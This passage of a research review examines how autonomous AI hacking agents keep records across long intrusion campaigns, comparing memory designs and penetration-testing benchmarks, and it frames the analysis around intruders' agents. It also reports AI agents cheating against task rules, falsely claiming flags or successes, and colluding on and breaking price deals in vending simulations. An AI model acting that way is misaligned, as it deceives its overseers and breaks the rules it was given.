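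CheckMate uses a conventional planning program to work out which sequences of actions are possible. For each action, somebody defines the preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and the effects, which hold afterwards. Reading a shared folder, for example, might require a valid account and a route to the server. The program applies its rules in the same way on day 100 as on day 1, so the language model does not have to work through long chains of logic in which it might contradict itself.

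The program relies on the facts and definitions it receives, so it can't use an action that nobody defined, and a false fact can lead it to plans that won't work. Classical planning also normally assumes that only the planner's own actions change anything. If an administrator resets a password, the program continues to treat the old one as valid until it receives a new observation.

### Graphs that date each fact

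A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things such as accounts, passwords and servers. A link between a password and a server, for example, could mean that the password opens the server. Peng and colleagues describe several penetration-testing systems that use graphs. LuaN1aoAgent links each piece of evidence to the hypotheses it supports, so it keeps some of the reasoning that summaries tend to drop.

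A temporal knowledge graph adds dates to the links. Graphiti, an open-source program that at least one attacker has used, stores both when a fact was true and when the system recorded it. These dates can be far apart, for example when an agent finds an old email on day 20 that mentions a password change on day 5.

The graph grows as the agent works. The harness passes each new piece of text to the software, which uses a language model to extract the things mentioned in the text and the relations between them. The software then looks for existing links about the same things, and a model checks whether the new fact contradicts any of them. If so, the software keeps the old link in the graph but gives it an end date. In a later session, the agent can look up what is true now or what was true on a given day, and it can trace a link back to its source text.

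Each of these steps can go wrong. The model may extract a relation that the text doesn't support, or enter one server twice because a scan gave its address and a document gave its name. If it misses a contradiction, the old and new facts both appear current, which is a state inconsistency. Peng and colleagues warn that invented facts can contaminate a graph and mislead all later planning. They also report that PTFusion, another graph-based system, sometimes got stuck repeating the same check after a tool failed because it gave too little weight to its past actions.

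### One password in three records

Suppose that a company has hired testers to attack a lab network with the help of an AI agent. On day 3 the agent finds a password that opens a file server. On day 9 the same login fails. On day 15 a new session needs a document from that server. Depending on the design, it might find one of these entries:

| Record | Entry on day 15 | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
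| Summary | "We have a password for the file server." | Try the password again |
| Notes file | "Day 3: password works on file server." Further down: "Day 9: file server login failed." | Depends on whether the session reads both lines |
| Dated graph | Password opens file server, from day 3 to day 9 | Look for another way in |

The summary is wrong because it kept the password, which looked like an achievement, and left out the failure, which was one of many failed commands that week. A different summariser might have kept only the failure. The new session would then not know that the account once had access to the server, which is useful to know because the account's new password would probably work there too.

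If the agent wrote both lines, the notes file contains a complete account. But a session that searches the file for "password" will find only the first line, because the second uses "login" instead.

The graph gives the best answer here, but its end date for the password is uncertain. The agent noticed the problem on day 9, but the password could have stopped working at any time after day 3. If the login failed because of a temporary lock, the graph wrongly marks the password as expired, and later sessions will have little reason to try it again. The dates make observed changes easier to follow, but the graph can't show changes that nobody has observed. If nobody had tried the password on day 9, the graph would still show it as valid on day 15.

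None of the three entries records why the login failed. The full transcript would contain the server's error message, which might explain it. An agent may be able to get back to that message from a graph that keeps its source texts, as Graphiti does, but not from a summary if the harness has deleted the original.

### Cost, checking and simultaneous writing

| Design | Cost | Fidelity | Ease of checking | Two agents writing at once |
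|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Cheap to store, expensive to reread | Complete | Holds all the evidence, but slow to search | Separate logs that somebody must merge |
| Compaction | A model call for each summary | Easily drops reasons and failures | Poor once the original is gone | Separate summaries that drift apart |
| Notes file | Low | Depends on what the agent chose to write | Easy for a person to read | One agent can erase the other's changes |
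| Task tree as text | The model updates it after every result | Keeps each task's status, but separates related facts | Easy to read, and a program can check its structure | One agent can erase the other's changes |
| Database with a controller | More engineering | Exact tool output, of which the model sees only part | Each observation matches real output | The controller can put changes in order |
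| Dated graph | Model calls for each new text | Keeps old and new facts, if the model extracts them correctly | Shows dates and sources, but needs queries | Risk of duplicates and wrong end dates |
| Planning program | Somebody must define the actions | Exact for what it covers | A program can check the logic | Both agents need the same current state |

The entries on simultaneous writing are inferred from how the formats work, not from experiments. Published designs mostly avoid simultaneous writing by making agents take turns. PentestGPT's controller assigns one task at a time, VulnBot's main phases run in sequence, and in Anthropic's three-agent harness one agent writes a file and another replies in it or in a new one. A campaign against a large network would be faster with several agents working at once, but they would need to share findings as they work.

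Two agents may open the same version of a plain text file, add their own notes and save. Whichever saves last erases the other's notes. If the erased notes included a warning that a password no longer works, nothing in the file shows that the warning was there.

Databases have long had ways to prevent this kind of loss, but they can't determine which of two conflicting reports is correct. Suppose one agent logs in to the file server from an office computer at 10:00, and a second agent fails with the same password from a laptop at 10:01, because the server accepts connections only from the office. Both reports are true, but a record with a single field for "password works" would keep only the second. A dated graph might mark the first fact as ending at 10:01, although the password still works from the office. To keep both facts, the record would have to include which machine each agent used.

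## Controlled tests of hacking agents that keep records

A test of how much a written record helps a hacking agent has to run the same agent on the same task with and without the record, and the task has to be long enough for the agent to forget something. Few published tests meet both conditions. Most use capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The flag makes success easy to check, but many of these challenges take an agent only minutes.

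### Intentest's graph of facts and intents

*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from keeping a structured record. Its agent, Intentest, attacks web applications and keeps its operational state in a graph with two kinds of entries. A fact is something the agent has confirmed by running a command. An intent is a step the agent plans to take because of certain facts.

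The formal definition is

G = (F, I, E_{F→I}, E_{I→F}),

where F is the set of facts and I the set of intents. The links in E_{F→I} lead from facts to the intents that they justify, and the links in E_{I→F} lead from successful intents to the facts that they produced. Any path through the graph therefore alternates between facts and intents, and no path returns to its starting point.

An intent may depend on more than one fact. In one of the hard challenges, the agent found that a website had leaked its source code and that the site ran an open-source program. Together, these facts justified comparing the leaked code with the public version, which revealed what the site's developers had changed. An agent that had forgotten the leak by the time it recognised the program would have had no reason to make the comparison.

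Each intent starts as "created" and becomes "claimed" when one of Intentest's worker agents takes it on. The worker must then keep signalling that it is still active. If the signals stop, the intent returns to "created" and another worker can claim it. Once a worker confirms a result, the intent becomes "concluded" and the new facts enter the graph. If one of these facts meets the overall goal, the intent becomes "completed" and the run ends.

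The workers coordinate only through the graph, and the software rejects any intent that doesn't start from confirmed facts. When an exploration task reaches its 180-second limit, the worker gets another 90 seconds to stop probing and report any partial facts in the output. A separate guidance module compares the situation with attack patterns from public reports and exercises and recommends what to try next.

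Wang and colleagues compared Intentest with five other systems and allowed each of them at most 40 rounds per challenge. In a round, the system assembles the context, generates an action and writes back the result. The paper gives success rates only as percentages, but these percentages and the reported significance values both fit 11 easy, 11 medium and 12 hard challenges, which gives the following counts:

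| System | Easy (of 11) | Medium (of 11) | Hard (of 12) | All (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 (88.2%) |
| VulnBot | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 (44.1%) |
| Claude Code | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 (41.2%) |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 (35.3%) |
| PentestGPT | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 (29.4%) |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (8.8%) |

All six systems ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Claude Code's result here is not evidence about Claude models. The differences between the systems must come from the software, the instructions or luck. Luck could explain Intentest's lead over VulnBot (p = 0.107) and Claude Code (p = 0.238) on the easy challenges, but it is an unlikely explanation for the lead over VulnBot (p = 0.020) and Claude Code (p < 0.001) on the hard ones.

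### How much of the gain comes from the graph

The rest of Intentest depends on its graph, so Wang and colleagues couldn't test the system without it and switched off the guidance module instead. Without the module, Intentest solved the same challenges but needed 11 rounds per success, up from 7, and 18.3 on the hard ones, up from 9.4.

Wang and colleagues give three arguments for the graph. First, Intentest solved the same challenges without guidance, so they conclude that its success must come from the graph and the scheduler that assigns the work. Second, VulnBot, whose agents share plain text instead of a graph, solved half as many. Third, VulnBot's logs contain the kinds of mistakes a graph should prevent. The researchers call this evidence "corroborating rather than conclusive" because VulnBot also uses different tools and organises its agents differently.

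Some mistakes in the logs are clear cases of state loss. VulnBot sometimes lost track of which machine it was on and searched for the flag on the attacking computer. When a flag appeared in the middle of a long output, the summary left it out and recorded only that the agent had collected some information. VulnBot also repeated stages it had already finished, and in longer tasks it started to treat flags it had already obtained as uncertain.

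Other mistakes have less to do with memory. VulnBot sometimes declared a stage successful when it had only worked out how an attack might go, and it ran the same preset scanners on every target. A better record wouldn't necessarily have prevented either mistake. Wang and colleagues still attribute all of these patterns to unreliable memory, which probably overstates how much the graph helps.

Claude Code's score of zero on the hard challenges is also difficult to interpret. It was allowed to give up on a challenge after a thorough effort, and it stopped after an average of 20.5 of its 40 rounds on the hard ones. It may have failed some of them because it gave up early.

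The challenge with the leaked source code is another reason for caution. Without the guidance module, Intentest still had the leak recorded in its graph, but it failed to connect the leak with what it could do next and spent many rounds scanning irrelevant pages.

The runs were also short. If all 40 rounds were exploration tasks that used their full 180 seconds and the extra 90, a run would last three hours, excluding planning time. Successful runs averaged about seven rounds. The tests therefore didn't include the longer gaps over which an agent must rely on its records in a real campaign.

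Once a worker has confirmed a fact in Intentest, nobody can change it. This protects the record from careless rewriting and works well for a challenge that stays the same throughout. But a company's network changes, so a permanent entry without an end date could become outdated and still look as reliable as the rest.

### Records that agents write and don't read

Besides reviewing designs, Peng and colleagues ran 13 frameworks twice on each of 22 web challenges and read the logs. They also tested two ordinary coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with little more than a short prompt and a terminal. Each successful run earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, for a maximum of 130 across both runs.

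| System | How it kept its findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | No dedicated memory; short, separate subtasks | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | A graph of tasks and a graph of causes | 83 |
| SickHackShark | Notes that the model sees at every call | 77 |
| Plain Kimi CLI | Built-in compaction | 72 |
| Plain Claude Code | Built-in compaction | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | Notes file and Claude Code's compaction | 68 |
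| H-Pentest | Summary once the history exceeds 6,400 tokens | 48 |
| Cruiser | Shared file, considered every six rounds | 42 |
| CHYing | The 10 most recent messages | 40 |
| VulnBot | Task graph within each phase | 27 |
| PentestGPT | Task tree | 18 |

The format of the record doesn't predict the score. Agents that keep graphs ranked near both the top and the bottom, and the winner, CTFSOLVER, had no dedicated memory. It mostly avoids the need for one by splitting up the work. One agent explores the target and suggests several leads, and other agents pursue them in parallel, each in a short run that rarely fills its context window. This works when each lead can succeed without the others. If one discovery in a campaign depended on another from the previous week, somebody would have to connect the results.

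Several systems had a record that helped little because the model never read it at the right time. Tinyctfer's agent often wrote notes, but Peng and colleagues found only two logs in which it read them. In one, it read them in the last round to summarise its work. In the other, the notes misled it into repeatedly trying the same type of attack. CHYing's code includes a tool for saving successful findings, but its developers never connected it to any of the agents. Cruiser checks only the current message for important findings, and only every sixth round, so a discovery in round seven may never reach the shared file.

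SickHackShark's harness inserts the important notes into every model call, so the model doesn't have to decide to read them. Peng and colleagues credit this for its success on a challenge that required exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. They also credit LuaN1aoAgent's graph of causes for its success on one of the hard challenges. The notes and the graph may well have helped, but plain Claude Code also solved each challenge at least once without either.

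An agent can keep well-structured records and still fail to use them. On one easy challenge, LuaN1aoAgent often kept trying to gain more access and ignored information it had already collected from the site's home page. It focused on the unfinished tasks in the graph, but the information it needed belonged to a finished one.

Compaction failed mostly when it came too early or was too crude. CHYing kept only its 10 latest messages and tended to repeat what it had already tried. H-Pentest started summarising at 6,400 tokens, before many clues had proved useful, so its summaries lost details that might have mattered later. Kimi CLI and Claude Code wait much longer, then keep a summary and the most recent rounds in full. In these tests, they usually needed to compact their history only on hard challenges.

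In another small example from the logs, Tinyctfer recorded a result without the reason for it. When a website rejected one of its inputs, the reply included the character that wasn't allowed, but Tinyctfer noted only that the site had blocked the input. Plain Claude Code kept the full reply in its context and could use it to choose the next attempt.

Agents also lost information when they reported to one another. In the sub-agent-autopt framework, the agent that carried out tasks told the planner too little about its failures, so the planner sometimes proposed nearly the same task again. Both agents were running at the same time, and the report came only moments after the failure. A session that starts a month later would have to rely on the same kind of report.

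Eight of the 13 frameworks also reported at least one incorrect flag, and this still happened when Peng and colleagues replaced the model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Challenge organisers can check a claimed flag immediately, but an intruder's agent that wrongly records a success might not detect the error until a later session relies on that record.

Some systems also had a library of general hacking knowledge, separate from what they learned about the target. Removing the library raised Cruiser's score from 42 to 57. The library contained examples of common passwords, and Cruiser had relied on them so heavily that it got stuck at simple login pages. Without the examples, it tried other passwords and got in. An agent could get stuck in the same way if it relies too heavily on an old entry in its own notes.

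Peng and colleagues reached most of these conclusions about memory by reading logs, not by running each framework with its memory switched on and off. The frameworks also differ in their tools and instructions. Rankings of whole systems can also change between tests. Plain Claude Code scored far above VulnBot in their test but slightly below it in the test by Wang and colleagues. The challenges and the setups differed, and either could have changed the order.

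### Whether stronger models still need the scaffolding

Changing the model can affect scores more than changing the framework. In the main comparison by Peng and colleagues, where the frameworks ran on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, CTFSOLVER scored 88 and XBow-Comp, a simpler system that uses Kimi CLI, scored 77. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scores were 106 and 99, and with GPT-5.2 they were 74 and 55. XBow-Comp with Claude Opus 4.6 therefore outscored CTFSOLVER with DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2.

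Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, built an agent in stages to see what each part contributed. They started with a single agent, then added an evaluator that could reject a proposed action before it ran. A third version also had a planner that explored the target first and wrote a plan. They ran each version three times on 30 web challenges and compared them with Claude Code, which ran once on each challenge with Claude Opus 4.5.

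All three versions solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once with GPT-5, and Claude Code also solved 19. With the older GPT-4.1, the single agent solved only nine. Using a better model therefore increased the number of challenges solved, but adding the extra parts did not.

The extra parts did make the agent more consistent. The single agent solved 12 challenges in all three runs, the version with an evaluator solved 14, and the full version solved 16. The average cost per challenge fell from $0.90 to $0.59 because the agent took fewer steps, although the average time rose from under 6 minutes to about 15. Consistency would matter to an intruder who gets only one attempt, since an agent that succeeds one time in three may alert the defenders on the first try.

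All three versions used the same kind of memory, a running transcript with compaction, so the experiment provides little evidence about which records work best. But one group of failures did involve memory. These occurred in challenges where the agent had to extract information piece by piece, with each step depending on the previous answer. As the accumulated material took up more of the context window, the agent reasoned less well and lost track of what it was doing. This happened in runs limited to 50 steps, so context can be a problem long before a campaign has lasted a day.

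More often, the agents failed because they didn't understand the target. The planner identified the right weakness in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agent exploited it in 19 of those. In the other seven, neither the planner nor Claude Code recognised the weakness, so a complete record of the agent's actions would not have helped.

Lovelace and colleagues came closer to a clean test of memory by switching the additional notes on and off within the same system. On one of the three practice machines, the planner opened the notes before 16 of its 27 decisions. On another, it made an average of 6.3 decisions with the notes and 9.0 without them. This apparent improvement may be due to chance, because there were only three runs in each condition and there was no forgetting for the notes to correct.

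Reading notes can also hinder an agent. In an early trial, the model that carried out the tasks could read the notes too. It used some of its limited turns to look things up and ended one step short of full control of the machine. The researchers then let only the planner read the notes.

In three failed runs of the older PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5, the agent kept trying variations of an approach that didn't work, even though its transcript contained information that pointed to a better one. In one run, it found a file whose name was the password, but it tried the file's contents as the password and never considered the name. Only the run with the long stretch of repeated analysis showed clear signs of forgetting, and even that one ended because the agent misread a piece of evidence.

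On tasks that take less than an hour, a strong model in an ordinary harness does about as well as a carefully engineered system, at least in the number of challenges solved. Intentest, which used a different model and different challenges, is an exception. Agents have little need for a record on short tasks, and Lovelace and colleagues recommend choosing targets that take long enough for the memory failure to occur.

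### A simulated attack that takes a person 20 hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a much longer task called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the task, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

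A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The new Mythos version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation that includes industrial systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up as a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, with compaction to keep long runs going. This fairly simple harness was enough for a task of this length.

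It is unclear how many times the agents had to compact their histories. If the token budget includes everything the model rereads at each turn, an agent with an average history of 200,000 tokens would use 100 million tokens in 500 turns. If the budget includes only new text, 100 million tokens would fill a one-million-token window about 100 times. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that a large token budget doesn't necessarily mean many compactions.

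The number of hours a task would take a person is also a poor guide to how much text it will produce, because a long task can produce a modest amount. In a separate set of AISI tasks, Mythos Preview completed all six that take an expert eight hours or more, in every attempt, with no more than 2.5 million tokens each.

In AISI's tests, models that relied on compaction kept completing more steps as they used more tokens, up to the token limit. The steps build on each other, since the attack requires stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. Compaction probably did not regularly destroy knowledge the agents needed, or their progress would have levelled off earlier.

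The simulation was easier than a real intrusion. It had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. An agent that forgot part of the network map could scan the network again using some extra tokens, whereas the same scan in a defended network might end the campaign. The agents also started with access to the network, so they didn't have to find a way in or keep one open for months.

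AISI concludes that Mythos Preview, once it has access, can attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own. AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In May it was developing tests with active defences, which would also test memory better.

In December 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues compared AI agents, including one called ARTEMIS, with professional testers on a live university network. Bouchari and colleagues list this paper among those that report near-human success. A live network is less predictable than a simulation because people keep using it during the test, so machines may go offline and accounts may change without any action by the agent. Comparing agents with human testers is useful for judging overall ability, but to find out how much ARTEMIS's performance depends on its records, researchers would have to run it again without them.

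### Weeks, changes and losses per handoff

None of these experiments follows an agent's record over weeks. The attack with the best-documented length takes a person 20 hours, while the median espionage intrusion lasts 122 days. An agent could perhaps spread 20 hours of work over four months, but by the end its earliest entries would be four months old. A test that runs without interruption can't show how well the agent would work from entries that old.

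The targets in the simulations and challenges also stay largely the same unless the agent changes them. Nobody resets a password or replaces a server in the middle of a run, so an agent loses nothing by never checking its old entries and wastes time if it does. Wang and colleagues list changing network policies among the features of real companies that their challenges lack.

No one has directly measured how often a fact gets lost at a handoff, either. The longest runs by Lovelace and colleagues offer a rough indication, because every fresh session depended on the database. The runs were too long for a single usage period with the model's provider, so the researchers paused them and resumed from the database, without leaving a gap in the record. Across about 170 tasks in three runs, the agent never repeated a task with an identical objective.

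That result doesn't rule out losses large enough to matter in a long campaign. Even if all 170 tasks count as opportunities for a repeat, a true repeat rate of 1.7% per task would produce no repeats about one time in 20. Losing even 1% of the record at each handoff would erase most of it over four months of daily sessions if the lost facts were never restored. Repeated tasks are also an indirect measure of forgetting, because an agent can forget a fact without repeating the task that produced it.

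Researchers could test an agent's record-keeping directly without running it for months. They could give it 100 facts about a simulated network, restart it 20 times while it works, and then check which facts it can still retrieve and use. If each restart lost 1% of the remaining facts and the agent recovered none, about 18 would be missing at the end. If the researchers also changed some passwords and machines between restarts, they could count the outdated entries that the agent still treated as current. They could then repeat the test with a summary, a notes file and a graph while keeping the model and tools the same.

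## Long agent runs outside hacking

Nobody has followed a hacking agent's records for weeks, but researchers have watched language models do other long tasks, from editing documents to running a shop. Some of these experiments measure how quickly models lose or damage information, which the hacking tests could not measure.

### Guesses that turn into facts

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model learns about its task bit by bit. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one maths problem about a boy making snowballs, the model learns in separate messages how many he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including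 programming and database queries.

Every model did worse than when it received the whole instruction at once, by 39% on average. The models kept about 95% of their performance when they got all the pieces together in a list, so the splitting itself did little harm. When the pieces came separately, the models' best runs were only somewhat worse than with the whole instruction, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a full answer too early and then rely on that answer even when it was wrong.

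The models invented facts and then failed to correct them. This wasn't state loss in the usual sense, since the earlier messages were still in the conversation. An agent that explores a network also learns about it piece by piece. It may decide on day 1 what a server is for and interpret everything it finds later based on that assumption.

Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the whole instruction and 59.1 when the pieces came one at a time. The score rose to 65.3 when the user repeated all earlier pieces in every message, and to 76.6 when the user restated everything once at the end. In both cases, the model's earlier wrong answers stayed in the history. A new session that starts from a list of facts doesn't have those answers in its history, so restarting can help an agent if its notes contain findings rather than guesses.

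In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Addressing that gap reduced the drop considerably. An intruder's agent would probably benefit less, because nobody in the victim's network is trying to explain anything to it.

Newer models still have the problem, though less uniformly. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), in which users also change their minds, reports drops of up to about 30%. GPT-5.1 often used up its 100 tool calls on programming tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before answering, found that at least one model kept nearly all its performance. Reasoning before answering didn't protect the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested. On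 a different test, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), it raised scores by 7 to 14 points in all five model families where the testers could switch it on and off.

The damage to earlier work is easiest to see in programming. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six mostly older models revised the same programs over eight rounds of requests. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost behaviour that had been correct, and later rounds rarely restored it.

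### How a model's own errors affect it

An agent that works from its own transcript sees its earlier mistakes as well as its successes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of those mistakes with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps a set of five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

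Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error. It then completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H, so the length at which it succeeds with probability s is

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a run of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. Raising its accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, extends the run to about 693 steps, ten times as long.

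In practice, accuracy per step declined over the course of a run. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers and varied how many of the replacements were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which they attribute to the longer text, and it fell further when the history contained more errors.

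They call this effect self-conditioning. A model that sees its own errors becomes more likely to make new ones. This may come from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake.

Larger models coped better with long histories, but even those with hundreds of billions of parameters remained prone to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For the other models, deleting the earlier history helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

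Reasoning also allowed much longer runs. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for agents built on current reasoning models, although the evidence that reasoning prevents it comes from one model family and a very simple task. An intruder's transcript also contains many failed commands, which aren't necessarily the model's mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks too, such as online shopping, but they didn't test whether a long list of failures that weren't the model's mistakes has the same effect.

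### Repeated summaries

Compaction can remove old errors from the context, but it can also remove information the agent needs. OpenAI's programming agent Codex displays a warning that several compactions can make the model less accurate, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with four models in the same harness. The agents had 6 to 10 hours to reproduce a research paper, rebuild a program or train a small language model. The researchers varied how early the harness summarised the history. At the earliest setting, 160,000 tokens, the GPT models went through an average of 15 to 28 summaries per run, compared with two or fewer at the latest setting, 380,000 tokens.

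Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well at every setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on the research papers with the earliest summaries and about 0.60 with later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely needed a summary, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of summary timing.

Salle and colleagues attribute the good results to the agents' files. If a summary left out something about the program, the agent could find it again by rereading its own code. The rules of the task were not in those files. When agents rebuilt a program, three rules against cheating in the first message forbade them to copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from it. After the first compaction, a rule stayed in the context only if the summary repeated it.

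| Summary | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share of rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% |

If every summary had dropped 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, about 3% would have survived ten summaries. In fact 36% did, so some rules must have been much more likely to survive than others. Losses also varied by model. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The later rows of the table probably come mostly from the GPT models, which compacted often, so part of the decline may reflect which runs reached that many summaries.

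Agents didn't start to cheat because their summaries left out the rules, since the cheating began before the first summary. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also have little reason to write that rule down.

The researchers then examined 44 real programming sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model writes down what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the rules. An intruder's rule against using stolen accounts at night is of this kind, because an agent that has lost it can still log in, though it may do so at night.

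Saving the whole history to a file before each compaction made little difference to the two newer models on the research papers and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. Using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6.

A summary can also make a guess look certain. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction an agent can't tell a plan it wrote from a fact it observed. Most of the 29 compaction prompts it surveyed ask for decisions and next steps, so the summaries mix plans with facts. The paper proposes checking each entry against earlier tool outputs and the previous summary, and deleting any entry that neither supports. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that as histories get longer, the length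 and content of summaries become less stable, which makes it harder to predict what will be lost.

### Documents that pass through many sessions

Notes on disk survive compaction, but an agent that reorganises its notes can damage them. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents, such as ledgers and recipes, from 52 fields and asked them to make an edit and then reverse it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files again. A model that made no mistakes would return the original. Each edit ran in a fresh session, so only the documents carried over, much as a notes file would in a long campaign.

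The scores measure how closely the result matches the original, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

The models in this test improved quickly, with only 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed some of the differences between models.

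GPT-5.4 lost an average of about 1.7% per edit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1.1%. These rates happen to be close to the made-up 1% per handoff in the earlier calculation. But the losses slowed over time. In a longer run, GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7 after 100 edits, whereas a constant 1.7% loss would have left it at about 19. That run repeated the same few edits, and a real record may not change that way.

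The damage was also less gradual than the averages suggest. About 80% of it came from round trips (an edit followed by its reverse) that lowered the score by at least 10 points, while some other round trips did almost no damage. More than half of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one drop that large within 20 edits. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, and an agent in a later session is less likely to notice altered content than missing content.

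The problem was worse in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Giving four models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their scores by an average of 6 points, although the harness was basic.

Each of these edits transformed the whole document, so an agent that only adds lines to the end of a file would probably do much less damage. Python code was the main exception, since 17 of the 19 models returned it almost unchanged after 20 edits.

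### Simulated and real shops

*Vending-Bench* (2025), a test by the company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine over more than 20 million tokens. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple. Some models made money in most of their runs, but every model had runs that derailed. Agents forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or went off on tangents from which they rarely returned.

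Forgetting an order is state loss, and misreading a schedule leaves the agent with a false belief about its stock. The tangents are closer to poor judgement. The failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory was probably not the main cause.

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds to the original benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

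In a more recent test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is 18% of the estimate for a good human strategy, but competition may reduce what anyone can earn. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. The model may have remembered the agreement and broken it anyway, though in a log this might look like forgetting.

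Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, an experiment they called Project Vend. Anthropic reported that the agent for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. The agent also announced that it would stop offering discounts, then offered them again within days. It is hard to say whether it had lost track of this plan or gave in to its customers.

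Poor judgement caused most of the economic damage in Andon Labs' real shops. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered customers credits that amounted to a loan on terms that were terrible for the shop.

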